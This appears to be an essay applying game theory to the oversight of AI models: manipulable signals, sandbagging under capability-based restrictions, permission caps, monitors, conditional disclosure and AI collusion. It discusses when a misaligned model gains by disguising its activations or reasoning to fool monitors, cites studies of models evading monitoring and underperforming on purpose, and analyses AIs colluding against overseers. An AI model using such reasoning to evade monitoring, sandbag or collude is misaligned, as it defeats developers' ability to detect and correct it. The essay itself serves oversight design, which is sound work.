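Vong's theorem for a different kind of mistake avoids this problem. It applies when some mixture of high and low effort would meet the consumers' standard. Suppose the committed firm works hard 60% of the time, so that 68% of its reports are good, but consumers expect 69%. A strategic firm can match their expectation by working hard about 63% of the time. It can then build a reputation, even though the committed firm itself falls short of the standard.

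## Readings that the model can influence

Hu's bound assumed that a misaligned model could choose its conduct but not its readings. If the model can also shift its readings, a better tool may not leave the developer better informed, because it gives the model more reason to interfere. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this effect between an investor and a startup.

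### A startup that can inflate its reports

The startup is either viable or not, and only the startup knows which. The investor sees a running total $X$ of its performance, such as subscriber numbers, which changes over time according to

$$dX = g\,dt + \sigma\,dB \ \text{ (viable)}, \qquad dX = a\,g\,dt + \sigma\,dB \ \text{ (not viable)}.$$

Here $g$ is the average growth of a viable startup, $B$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its size. A bad startup would show no growth on average, but it can inflate its figures, for instance with special promotions. Its *mimicking intensity* $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a viable startup's growth that the bad startup fakes.

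- The *signal-to-noise ratio* $\psi = g/\sigma$ measures how sharp the signal is.
- The investor can pull out only when an opportunity arises, such as a board meeting. Opportunities arrive at random, on average $\eta$ times per unit of time, and pulling out is final.
- While the investor stays, a bad startup earns $u$ per unit of time if it mimics fully and $u + c$ if it doesn't mimic at all, so $c$ is the cost of mimicking. It earns nothing once the investor leaves.
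- The investor gains by dropping a bad startup and loses by dropping a viable one. The reports matter to it only as evidence.
- The startup discounts the future at rate $r_1$ and the investor at rate $r_2$. A low rate means patience.

The investor believes with probability $p$ that the startup is bad. If it is bad, the log odds of this belief rise on average by $\psi^2(1-a)^2/2$ per unit of time. This rate is the relative entropy of the signal. In Hu's model it was a fixed property of the tool, but here it depends on $a$, so the startup partly controls how fast the investor learns.

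A bad startup never mimics fully in equilibrium. If the investor expected it to, the reports would carry no information and the investor would ignore them. The startup could then stop paying $c$ without consequence.

### Why mimicking peaks where the investor starts to leave

In their first theorem, Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium among those in which behaviour depends smoothly on the current belief. In this equilibrium, the investor leaves at the first opportunity once $p$ exceeds a cutoff $p^*$. An impatient bad startup never mimics, while a patient one mimics only at intermediate beliefs, and most intensely at $p^*$.

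Whenever the startup mimics part of the time, it must be indifferent between faking a little more and a little less. This gives

$$1 - a = \frac{r_1 c}{\psi^2\,|v'|},$$

where $|v'|$ is the amount of value the startup loses when the log odds against it rise by one unit. At low $p$ the investor is far from leaving, so a slightly worse reputation costs little and the startup saves its money. At high $p$ the investor will almost certainly leave at the next opportunity, and the startup gives up. In between, $|v'|$ is largest at the cutoff, where a small change in belief decides whether the investor stays. The formula also shows that mimicking rises with the sharpness of the signal and falls with its cost.

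In the paper's worked example, $r_1 = r_2 = 0.5$, $\eta = 2$, $\psi = 1.5$ and $u = c = 1$. The investor gains 1 by dropping a bad startup and loses 1 by dropping a viable one. Without reports, it would drop the startup once its belief that the startup is bad exceeded 0.5. With reports, it waits until that belief reaches about 0.57, because waiting brings information. A bad startup mimics a viable one when the belief is between about 0.20 and 0.63. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives expected performance as a share of what a viable startup would achieve.

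| Belief that the startup is bad | Mimicking intensity | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.565 (cutoff) | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |

Expected performance is $1 - p + pa$, because viable startups always perform and bad ones perform only as far as they mimic. Performance falls as suspicion first grows, since the startup is more likely to be bad. It improves between a suspicion of 0.35 and the cutoff, because a bad startup increases its faking faster than the investor's belief worsens, and then it collapses. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs whenever a bad startup mimics at all, provided that stopping opportunities arrive often enough. They compare it with Luckin Coffee, which reported a 470% increase in items sold in the third quarter of 2019. Its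 shares fell 75% the following April, after it was suspected of fabricating sales and then admitted it.

The investor discounts the improvement because it knows how much a bad startup would fake at each belief. At the cutoff, it reacts to a surprising report only 17% as strongly as it would if nobody faked, and it learns at about 3% of the speed. A developer in the same position should give little credit to readings that improve after the model has reason to think it is under suspicion.

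### When a sharper signal stops helping

If the signal becomes extremely sharp, any bad startup that doesn't mimic a good one almost fully will reveal itself almost at once, so it has to choose between mimicking almost fully and not mimicking at all.

If it mimics fully and the investor stays, it earns $u$ per unit of time indefinitely. If it reveals itself, it stops paying for mimicry and earns $u + c$ until the next stopping opportunity. After discounting, this is worth an average of

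$$\frac{r_1}{r_1 + \eta}\,(u + c).$$

The two are equal when $u(r_1 + \eta) = r_1(u + c)$, which simplifies to

$$\eta = \frac{r_1 c}{u}.$$

With the example's numbers, this dividing rate is 0.5. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.25, but the payoff comparison in its proof gives 0.5.) Below this rate, the bad startup prefers exposure because it can earn the higher income for a long time before anyone acts. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the investor's payoff below this rate approaches what it would earn if it knew the type. Above the rate, the payoff approaches what the investor would earn with no signal.

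An investor that starts at a belief of 0.5 earns nothing without information. With an extremely sharp signal, it earns 0.08 if opportunities arrive at a rate of 0.1 and 0.25 if they arrive at just under 0.5. At a rate of 2, it would earn 0.40 if it knew the startup's type, but with the signal it earns almost nothing because the bad startup now mimics the good one. A slower investor can therefore earn more than a faster one, because its slowness works as a commitment not to act on bad news immediately, which makes mimicry less worthwhile.

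With fast decisions, the investor still learns, but it learns nothing that would change its decision. If its belief that a startup is bad starts at 0.75, the belief moves almost immediately to either 1 or about 0.5. Out of 100 such startups, 75 are bad. Fifty of the bad ones are exposed at once, and the remaining 50 startups are half good and half bad. The investor gains nothing, because it would have dropped all 100 anyway and is indifferent about the remaining 50. If the belief starts below 0.5, it moves more and more slowly as it approaches 0.5 and never crosses it.

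A signal of pure noise is also worthless, but a signal of some intermediate sharpness always gives the investor a higher payoff than no information. An investor who acts quickly therefore has a best level of sharpness, and sharpening the signal beyond it lowers the payoff.

Patience has a similar effect. If the startup becomes very patient while the investor doesn't, or if both become patient at comparable rates, the investor again ends up with no useful information. If only the investor becomes very patient, it can wait until it is nearly certain, and its payoff approaches the full-information level. Hu's exogenous signals, by contrast, weakened an imitator's guarantee no matter how patient the imitator was.

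### What the cost of faking means for an AI model

In the AI version, the developer corresponds to the investor, the misaligned model to the bad startup, and a stream of readings to the reports. The model earns $u$ from staying in service if it disguises its internals and $u + c$ if it doesn't. It might lose $c$ because it plans less well toward its own aims when it has to keep the relevant thoughts weak or away from where the developer looks.

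A model can also manipulate its conduct, and a capable one can fake good conduct by giving up only the chance to misbehave. Internals may be harder to fake, which is their main advantage in the theory. The next table keeps the example's other numbers but fixes the value of undisguised service, $u + c$, at 2 and varies how much of that value the disguise uses up.

| Cost of disguise as a share of the value of service | Mimicking intensity at the cutoff | Speed of learning there, compared with no mimicking | Dividing rate |
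|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | over 99.99% | almost 0 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 83% | 3% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 36% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 15% | 73% | 4.5 |

A moderate cost has very little effect. At 25%, the developer learns almost nothing from the readings just when it has to decide whether to withdraw the model. At 90%, the readings keep most of their value. If the model can't shift its readings at all, the signal is exogenous and the calculations for repeated readings apply.

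For extremely sharp readings, the developer approaches full information only if the cost is a larger share of the value of service than

$$\frac{\eta}{r_1 + \eta}.$$

This is 80% in the example. If the developer could withdraw the model on any given day and the model discounted the future at 10% a year, the cost would need to be about 99.97%. Developers do seem to act quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors the model internally and alerts people who can stop its work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. But a patient model would lose little from two weeks out of service. The relevant rate is how often the developer has a real chance to remove the model for good, which may be much less often than daily.

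### Evidence for a high cost and a low one

A misaligned model working toward a hidden goal has to represent that goal and the facts relevant to it. Suppressing those representations could make its plans worse, so the model has some reason to keep them active. This argument is based on how planning works, and experiments test it only indirectly.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that readings are hard for a model to influence, in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They repeatedly showed ten open-weight models a score computed from the models' own activations and asked them to raise or lower it. When the models could choose what to write, some moved the score by as much as 24 points on a 100-point scale. But the score moved just as far when a different model of similar ability chose the sentences. The models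 appeared to have learned which sentences move the score, which takes no special access to their own internals.

The researchers then fixed the sentence, so that only the model's internal processing of it could change the score. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, the scores under the two instructions differed by at most about two points. Baldelli and colleagues also tested eight models against six safety monitors, including one for deception, using sentences that the monitors would flag. Averaged over the monitors, no model lowered the score when asked to, and one raised it by about a point.

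The experiment with free choice of sentences also matters for the theory, because a reading depends partly on the text the model is processing, and the model writes much of that text. A developer who reads activations while the model does ordinary work is therefore still partly observing conduct, and the model can influence that part as easily as it can choose its words. Fixing the text, or asking questions that the model has to answer, removes some of this influence.

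*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to expect that models can influence these readings easily. The researchers tested 25 open-weight models and found that most could strengthen a simple concept, such as bread, in their activations on request, or keep it near its normal level. This was sometimes enough to hide the concept from several kinds of monitor. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and in two models whose training the researchers could follow, the ability grew during ordinary training.

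One model also solved algebra problems while keeping an unrelated concept in mind, and its accuracy didn't fall at any level of difficulty. Adding the concept seems to have barely affected its performance, but a misaligned model would have to remove a thought that its plan depends on, which could impair its performance much more. Kowalski and colleagues also found the control to be coarse, and they note that deception may be harder to control than the concept of bread because models may represent it in a more distributed way. But their monitors had no special protection against evasion.

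The two experiments test different kinds of control. Keeping bread out of mind hardly conflicts with copying a sentence about a bus. A misaligned model would need something closer to processing a false statement without any internal sign that it is false, and Baldelli and colleagues found almost no control of that kind. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and don't rule out that more capable models would do better. But Kowalski and colleagues found that control doesn't rise with the number of parameters, and that newer models in most families had less of it, or at least less of the kind that their tests could measure.

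Written reasoning is an example of a signal that can quickly become easier for models to influence. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models follow instructions about their reasoning less reliably than instructions about their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely only on its written reasoning.

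The difficulty of influencing a reading probably also depends on the task. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the model still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. If activations are also harder to control during complex tasks, a developer would learn most from readings taken while the model works on difficult tasks. The algebra experiment supports this only faintly, since the model's control weakened only slightly as the problems got harder.

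Readings can become less reliable under training pressure, however hard it was for the original model to influence them. A developer who measures this difficulty once shouldn't assume that it stays the same.

### How well the startup model fits

The startup's viability is fixed for the whole game, and all its reports concern that one fact. A language model's relevant state, however, may change with context. For instance, the Bird Labs model's denials to free users got past the probe without any effort by the model, so some apparently successful mimicry may require no effort. A good record in one context would then be weak evidence of the type in another.

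The startup also knows exactly what the investor thinks of it, because both see the same reports. It can therefore save its effort for when the investor's belief is near the cutoff. A developer can keep readings private. A model that didn't know what the developer thought of it couldn't time its mimicry, so it would have to either disguise itself all the time or take a risk. The disguise would then take more effort in total, although a patient model might still make that effort.

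The game assumes that everyone knows $c$, which is harder to defend. The experiments measure whether a model can shift its activations. They provide much less evidence about what it gives up by doing so. Measuring that would require comparing how well it pursues a hidden aim with and without the disguise. Misjudging $c$ can be a serious mistake. Suppose a developer believes that the disguise uses up 90% of the value of service, and so expects a mimicking intensity of 15% at the cutoff. If the disguise actually uses up little of that value and the model mimics fully, then with the example's signal the developer's estimated odds of misalignment would more than halve, on average, in each unit of time, even though the model is misaligned. Baldelli and colleagues also found that their monitors' scores drifted by tens of points over a session whatever the model was trying to do, so a developer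 could mistake drift for a change in the model.

The most pessimistic results depend on an investor who can't promise to ignore what it learns. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies decision-makers who can make such promises. The more strongly a decision depends on manipulable data, the more people manipulate the data, so the decision-maker should commit to reacting less than the data seems to justify. When the model can influence its reading, a milder reaction can therefore keep the reading informative, whereas in the deployment game, where the model couldn't change its reading, the useful promise was to be stricter than the evidence warranted.

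A developer might make a promise of this kind through a published rule, and Ekmekci and colleagues mention deadlines and grace periods as possibilities for investors. But reacting slowly is much more dangerous for an AI developer than for the investor they describe, who postpones the benefit of leaving a bad startup but suffers no extra harm while waiting. A misaligned AI model in service may do irreversible damage during the delay, so the argument for delay holds only where other safeguards limit what the AI model can do.

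An equivalent version of their model suggests a safer way to weaken the incentive to mimic. In it, the truth about the startup comes out by itself at some random time, at an average rate of $\delta$. This has the same effect on a bad startup as impatience, because it may not be around to enjoy the rewards of its disguise. If its own discount rate is $\hat r_1$, the dividing rate becomes

$$\frac{(\hat r_1 + \delta)\,c}{u}.$$

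With $u = c$ and a discount rate of 0.1, a sharp signal is useless to an investor who gets an opportunity every two years. If the truth also comes out once a year on average, the dividing rate rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the same signal almost fully reveals the type. For an AI developer, an occasional investigation that the model can't influence could have the same effect. It would catch some misaligned models directly and make the ordinary readings in between more informative, because a model has less to gain from disguising itself if it will be exposed sooner or later.

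## Types that can be proved or withheld, and how much freedom to grant

A reading is evidence that the developer collects, but sometimes the player can supply evidence by proving its type. A proof is stronger evidence than good conduct because no other type can produce it, but the player decides whether to show it. The developer then has to decide what a missing proof means and how much freedom to give a model that can't offer one.

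### What silence implies

Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common, and each seller holds an unforgeable certificate of quality. If all the sellers hid their certificates, buyers would pay a price of 3, the average quality, so sellers with quality 4 or 5 would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's quality to average 2, so sellers with quality 3 would show their certificates too. The average among the rest would fall to 1.5, and sellers with quality 2 would do the same. In the end only sellers with quality 1 would stay silent, and buyers could infer every seller's quality.

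Economists call this process unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces it to work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, and describes conditions that stop it. One of these, from a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, is uncertainty about whether the player has any proof to show. If half the sellers at every quality have no certificate, an uncertified good sells for about 2.57 in equilibrium. Sellers with certificates for quality 1 or 2 hide them and get that price, while sellers with better certificates show them.

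An aligned AI model may be unable to prove its alignment, like a good seller without a certificate. Suppose a share π of aligned models can prove their alignment and do so, while no misaligned model can. A missing proof then multiplies the odds of alignment by 1 − π. If the starting probability of alignment is 0.80, a missing proof lowers it to zero when every aligned model can prove its alignment, to 0.67 when half can, and to 0.79 when one in twenty can. Developers therefore shouldn't count a missing proof against a model while such proofs are rare.

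Being able to prove its type can also make a player worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker faces a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table gives both sides' payoffs for each of the attacker's choices.

| Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff if strong | Defender's payoff if weak | Attacker's payoff against a strong defender | Attacker's payoff against a weak defender |
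|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |

If the attacker can't learn the defender's type, a minor attack gives the attacker the highest expected payoff, and the defender gets 2. Adding an AI adviser that knows the type, wants what the defender wants and can publish proof lowers the defender's average payoff to −3.5. When the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. When the adviser publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, and the defender gets −10. Each case occurs half the time.

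An adviser that could commit to silence would keep the payoff at 2. Without that commitment, it will always want to speak up for a strong defender, who gains 1 from the proof, even though a weak defender then loses 12. In a second example from Mattsson and colleagues, private advice also does harm. The adviser informs only the defender, but the defender's payoff still falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker knows about the adviser and changes its plan.

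### Capability can be concealed but not counterfeited

Sometimes an agent can prove that it is one type but can't prove that it is another. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied such cases in 1986 under the name of partial verification, where each type can pose as some of the other types but not all. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the idea to AI. In their framework, one AI can pose as another if it can pass every evaluation that the other can pass. A capable model can therefore pose as a weak one by failing hard problems on purpose, but a weak model can't pose as a capable one because it can't solve those problems.

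The developer announces a rule that sets a model's permissions or rewards according to what it reports about itself. A "report" can be an evaluation score, an interview answer, a record from a trial period or behaviour in training. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the developer can achieve an outcome with some rule, they can also achieve it with a rule under which every type reports honestly and then follows instructions. Such a rule must also deter a model from combining misreporting with disobedience, for example by posing as weak and then using its full ability to do something forbidden. Training can produce this pattern without any planning by the model if it removes only the misconduct that developers catch.

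The first application is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. Each situation calls for some action θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer wants the AI's action to equal θ and loses the square of any gap between the two. The AI prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Its capability *c* is the highest action it can take, and the developer can impose a lower cap, such as a spending limit.

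If the developer knows the bias *b*, and *b* is at most 1/2, the best cap is 1 − *b*. When the cap binds, the AI overshoots in some situations by at most *b* and undershoots in others by at most the distance from the cap to 1. The best cap makes these two limits equal, so a more biased AI should get a tighter cap.

The effect of sandbagging depends on how bias varies with capability. If more capable models are less biased, the developer wants to give them looser caps, so they gain nothing by hiding their ability. Less capable models would benefit from a looser cap but can't fake the score required to get it. The developer therefore does as well as if it could see every model's capability and bias directly.

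If more capable models are more biased, evaluation doesn't help the developer. In one of the paper's examples, bias is 0.4*c* − 0.1, so the most capable model, with *c* = 1, has a bias of 0.3 and should get a cap of 0.70. But if the developer used the ideal cap for every score, this model could lower its score to 0.79 and get a cap of 0.79. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single cap for everyone is optimal, at about 0.75 if capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If bias peaks at middling capability, the best rule gives the middle group one shared cap and loosens it for the most capable models, which can prove they aren't in that group.

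The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI resemble the unfavourable case, because they impose stricter conditions on models that score higher on dangerous capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Their result assumes that the developer can only grant or withhold permissions. Their general theorem suggests rewarding high scores with more than the model would gain from a looser cap. Weaker models can't earn the reward, so it doesn't give them a new reason to lie. The reward must be something that the model values and the developer can spare. Better measurement would also help, because adding a little noise to a model's internals sometimes exposes abilities it has been hiding, which would leave it with fewer types to pose as.

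### One limit for every model

A model cannot certify its alignment in this way, because a misaligned model can do anything an aligned one can, including anything that might demonstrate alignment. Bergemann and colleagues therefore consider AIs that are all fully capable and differ only in their bias, so every type can make every report. The developer knows the mean bias $\bar b$ and the variance σ² across the models it might have.

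The developer would gain nothing by offering a menu of permissions and letting each model choose. A more biased AI chooses a looser limit, or at least no tighter one, but the developer wants a tighter limit for it. For any menu, there is a single limit that lies between what each type would choose and what the developer would want for that type, so moving every type to this limit never increases the loss. Paying models to accept tighter limits wouldn't help either. The most biased models lose the most from a tight limit, so any payment large enough to persuade them would also persuade the less biased ones.

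The best common cap is

$$1-\sqrt{\bar b^{2}+\sigma^{2}},$$

provided that no possible bias exceeds the cap itself. Since $\bar b^2+\sigma^2$ equals E[*b*²], the average squared bias, the developer's expected loss is

$$E[b^2]-\tfrac23\big(E[b^2]\big)^{3/2}-\tfrac23E[b^3].$$

Suppose the bias is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. The best cap is then about 0.71, and the expected loss is 0.0468. Without a cap the loss would be 0.085, slightly worse than the 0.083 the developer would get by dropping the AI and always choosing 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) use a similar safeguard in *Friend or Foe*, where they limit the share of patients whose treatment an AI of unknown alignment can influence.

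Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean low variance in a model's bias, so that the developer has a precise idea of how biased the model will be. The cap depends only on the sum of the squared mean bias and the variance, so interpretability and average alignment are perfect substitutes in setting it. A model known to have a bias of 0.29 would get the same cap as the uncertain one in the example.

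The two are complements in the developer's payoff, so improving either one raises the value of improving the other. The developer gives a better-aligned model a looser cap, and then loses more from not knowing its exact bias. Without a cap, the loss would be $\bar b^2+\sigma^2$, and the value of improving one would not depend on the level of the other.

### Narrowing the spread and reading one model

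Variance in this sense is low when a training method produces models that are all much alike. Measuring one model's bias doesn't change the range of possible models, but it shows the developer which of them it has.

The value of an exact reading follows from the same formulas. When the developer knows the bias, the variance is zero and the loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. Averaging this over the possible models and subtracting it from the loss under the common cap gives

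$$\text{value of an exact reading}=\tfrac23\Big(E[b^3]-\big(E[b^2]\big)^{3/2}\Big).$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models have the same bias. Each possible bias must be at most 1/2. Above that level, the best cap stays at 1/2, the AI takes the same action in every situation, and the loss is 1/12 regardless of the bias.

If a model's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, an exact reading of it reduces the loss from about 0.0468 to 0.0417. The developer loosens the cap to 0.9 for the less biased model and tightens it to 0.6 for the more biased one. Somewhat more than half of the gain comes from the extra freedom for the less biased model. The gain is small compared with that from the common cap, which alone cut the loss from 0.085 to 0.0468.

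The formula extends to noisy readings. Write *m* for the average squared bias that the developer expects after seeing the result. The reading is then worth

$$\tfrac23\Big(E[m^{3/2}]-\big(E[m]\big)^{3/2}\Big).$$

Suppose a reading flags the more biased model with probability 0.7 and the less biased one with probability 0.05. The developer sets a cap of 0.61 after a flag and 0.79 otherwise, and the expected loss is 0.0447. This reading has about 41% of the value of an exact one. A weak reading had no value when the developer could only deploy or reject a model, but the developer can adjust a cap slightly in response to any evidence. This assumes the model can't influence the reading.

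The next table compares an exact reading with a training method that eliminates the spread. In each row, the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below the mean.

| Mean bias | Loss avoided by removing the spread | Loss avoided by an exact reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| 0.25 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| 0.4 | −0.0021 | 0.0039 |

In the last row, removing the spread hurts the developer. A developer whose models all have a bias of 0.4 loses 0.0747, compared with 0.0726 when the bias is 0.3 or 0.5 and the developer doesn't know which. With the spread, the cap limits the damage from the more biased model, while the developer still gains from the freedom given to the less biased one. Bergemann and colleagues show that, when the spread is symmetric, a small reduction in variance helps if the cap is more than twice the mean bias and hurts if the cap is lower. The reduction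 always hurts when the mean bias is above one-third.

A reading can't hurt a developer in this way, because the developer could ignore the result and keep the common cap. The reading also becomes more valuable as the mean bias rises, because the cap on a more biased AI binds in more situations and so matters more to set correctly. Better average alignment thus makes a predictable training method more valuable but an exact reading less valuable, at least when caps are the developer's only instrument and the spread is symmetric.

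Caps also affect which training method a developer would choose. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which methods that reduce the average bias also make the bias less predictable. A developer that lets the AI act freely picks a method with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One that uses the best cap picks a method with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because it relies on the cap to contain the worst models. If the cap were easier to evade than the developer thought, the second choice could be more dangerous.

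### When a monitor does the reading

A developer may use one AI to observe another's bias. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that observes a strong AI's bias exactly, for instance from its written reasoning, but can't do the task itself. The monitor may have its own bias *w*. The developer can let the monitor approve the strong AI or replace it with the fixed action 1/2, choose which actions to permit, or set rewards for actions.

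Rewards are the most powerful instrument. If the monitor subtracts 2(*b* − *w*) times the action from the strong AI's payoff, the strong AI chooses θ + *w*. The developer's loss is then *w*², however biased the strong AI is. The table applies their formulas to the strong AI with a bias of 0.1 or 0.4. Without a monitor, the common cap gives a loss of 0.047.

| Monitor's own bias | Approve or replace | Choose permitted actions | Set rewards |
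|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.090 |

Giving the monitor more power helps when its bias is small but can hurt when its bias is large. With a bias of 0.3, all three arrangements are worse than using the common cap with no monitor.

The top row also shows how much the value of a reading depends on what the developer can do with it. A developer who can set rewards but has no reading could subtract 0.5 times the action from the AI's reward. This cancels the average bias of 0.25 and leaves a loss of 0.0225. An exact reading would eliminate that loss, so it could be worth up to 0.0225, more than four times its value when the developer can only set a cap. But this assumes that the AI weighs these rewards against its own aims in a known way, and a developer who doesn't know those aims can hardly be sure of that.

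Bergemann and colleagues also design a set of reward schedules that makes even a biased monitor report the strong AI's bias truthfully. The developer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. Each schedule corrects for one reported bias and makes two extreme actions, far outside the useful range, tempting to a strong AI whose real bias is different. If the monitor misreports the bias, the strong AI takes an extreme action in some situations, which harms the monitor more than lying could benefit it. If the monitor reports truthfully, the strong AI chooses θ.

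The scheme punishes honest mistakes as well as lies. Suppose the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8, which are extreme enough to deter any monitor with a bias of up to 0.1, and the monitor misreads the strong AI's bias by 0.05. The strong AI then takes an extreme action 5% of the time, and the developer's expected loss is about 0.036. If an unbiased monitor that sets ordinary rewards made the same mistake, the loss would be only 0.0025. Since real readings have errors, it seems unwise to make extreme actions available to a powerful AI based on such a reading.

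Two other schemes use AIs to expose one another without reading their internals. In peer scoring, the developer rewards each AI according to how well its reported type predicts the others' reports. If different types hold different beliefs about the others, honest reporting earns the best expected score, and large enough rewards can support any behaviour the AIs are capable of. But the developer has to know what each type believes, and the AIs might still settle on a different equilibrium. In the second scheme, two AIs have opposing biases linked by a known curve. The developer ties their rewards together so that a small difference between their actions reveals both biases, and the same rewards then correct those biases.

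### Disclosure on the AI's own terms

A player may refuse to prove its type because the proof would reveal too much else. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also learn which of two locations contains a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the location, but not if it had to guess. So even a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers less territory than a strong Country 2 will accept, and the two countries fight. Unravelling fails here even though Country 2 can always prove its type.

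DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a solution. Each player acts through a program that can inspect the other players' programs and reveals the player's type only to those that have committed to an agreed response. For example, Country 2 would let inspectors in only if Country 1's program was bound to accept a peaceful split and forgo the sneak attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which every player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement that players be willing to state their types honestly without proof, which rules out some efficient outcomes in games without verified disclosure.

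Two programs that each check what the other will do before acting could go on checking forever. To avoid this, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If that probability is 1%, a player who deviates can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

The scheme is hard to put into practice because an AI would have to show that the program it shares controls its behaviour, and sharing the program might reveal the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the AIs could inspect one another inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything forbidden.

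An aligned AI that conceals its capability because it expects to be halted might disclose it conditionally, opening itself to inspection if the developer first committed not to halt it for being capable. A developer with an interpretability tool that works without the AI's consent doesn't need this bargain, but the AI then loses the protection the bargain would have given it.

### AIs that can read one another

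The same mutual transparency can help AIs cooperate against the people overseeing them. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues study this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The researchers treat mutual cooperation as collusion. For example, two AIs that should report each other's misconduct might both keep quiet.

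The players are eight small programs, not language models. One of them cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Each program receives partial information about which of the eight it faces. The researchers measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. They also vary how confident a program must be before it cooperates.

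When programs needed 80% confidence, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population evolved towards it. When programs needed only 50% confidence, 7% transparency was enough if the information concerned the opponent's code, and 14% if it concerned the opponent's behaviour. Programs that required certainty colluded only under full transparency.

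These thresholds are specific to the eight programs and depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in the length of mathematical proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. The mechanism applies more generally. A program has reason to cooperate if its opponent would detect a switch to defection and defect in return.

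Duclaux and colleagues also prove that transparency makes no difference when both players can switch to any action without changing what the other observes. If neither player randomises, the only possible outcomes are then those of the ordinary game. A test of behaviour has this weakness whenever a program can recognise inputs that the test doesn't cover, because the program can behave differently on them unnoticed. Evidence from a model's internals therefore adds something only if the model can't change its behaviour without changing the evidence.

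Their proof covers each player separately, so it also applies when only one player can read the other. Suppose a monitor can read the AI it oversees, but that AI learns nothing about the monitor. The monitor could switch from keeping quiet to reporting without the other AI noticing, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma it always gains by doing so. Collusion therefore can't be an equilibrium unless the players randomise, however well the monitor can read the other AI. Developers who use one AI to inspect another should hide the monitor's workings and its readings from the AI under inspection.

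## Choosing among models whose types are partly visible

All the games so far began with a fixed share of misaligned models. In practice, developers also change that share by discarding some models, training others further and building new ones from those that did well. If they base these choices on readings, the readings affect which types exist as well as how each type behaves. Economists have similarly asked whether an honest disposition can survive among people if others can partly see it.

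### How a visible conscience can survive

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts from the observation that a blush may reveal a lie, but people will trust someone they know to be a blusher. In his model, tastes spread or die out according to how well their holders do. Cooperators have a conscience and carry a visible but noisy sign of it, which defectors, who have no conscience, can partly copy.

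A simpler example than Frank's model shows why both types survive. Suppose 80% of cooperators and 30% of defectors carry the sign. A cooperator earns 2 when trusted, a defector earns 3, and both earn nothing otherwise. The truster gains 1 from a cooperator and loses 1 to a defector, so they trust only if the probability that the other party is a cooperator is above one half.

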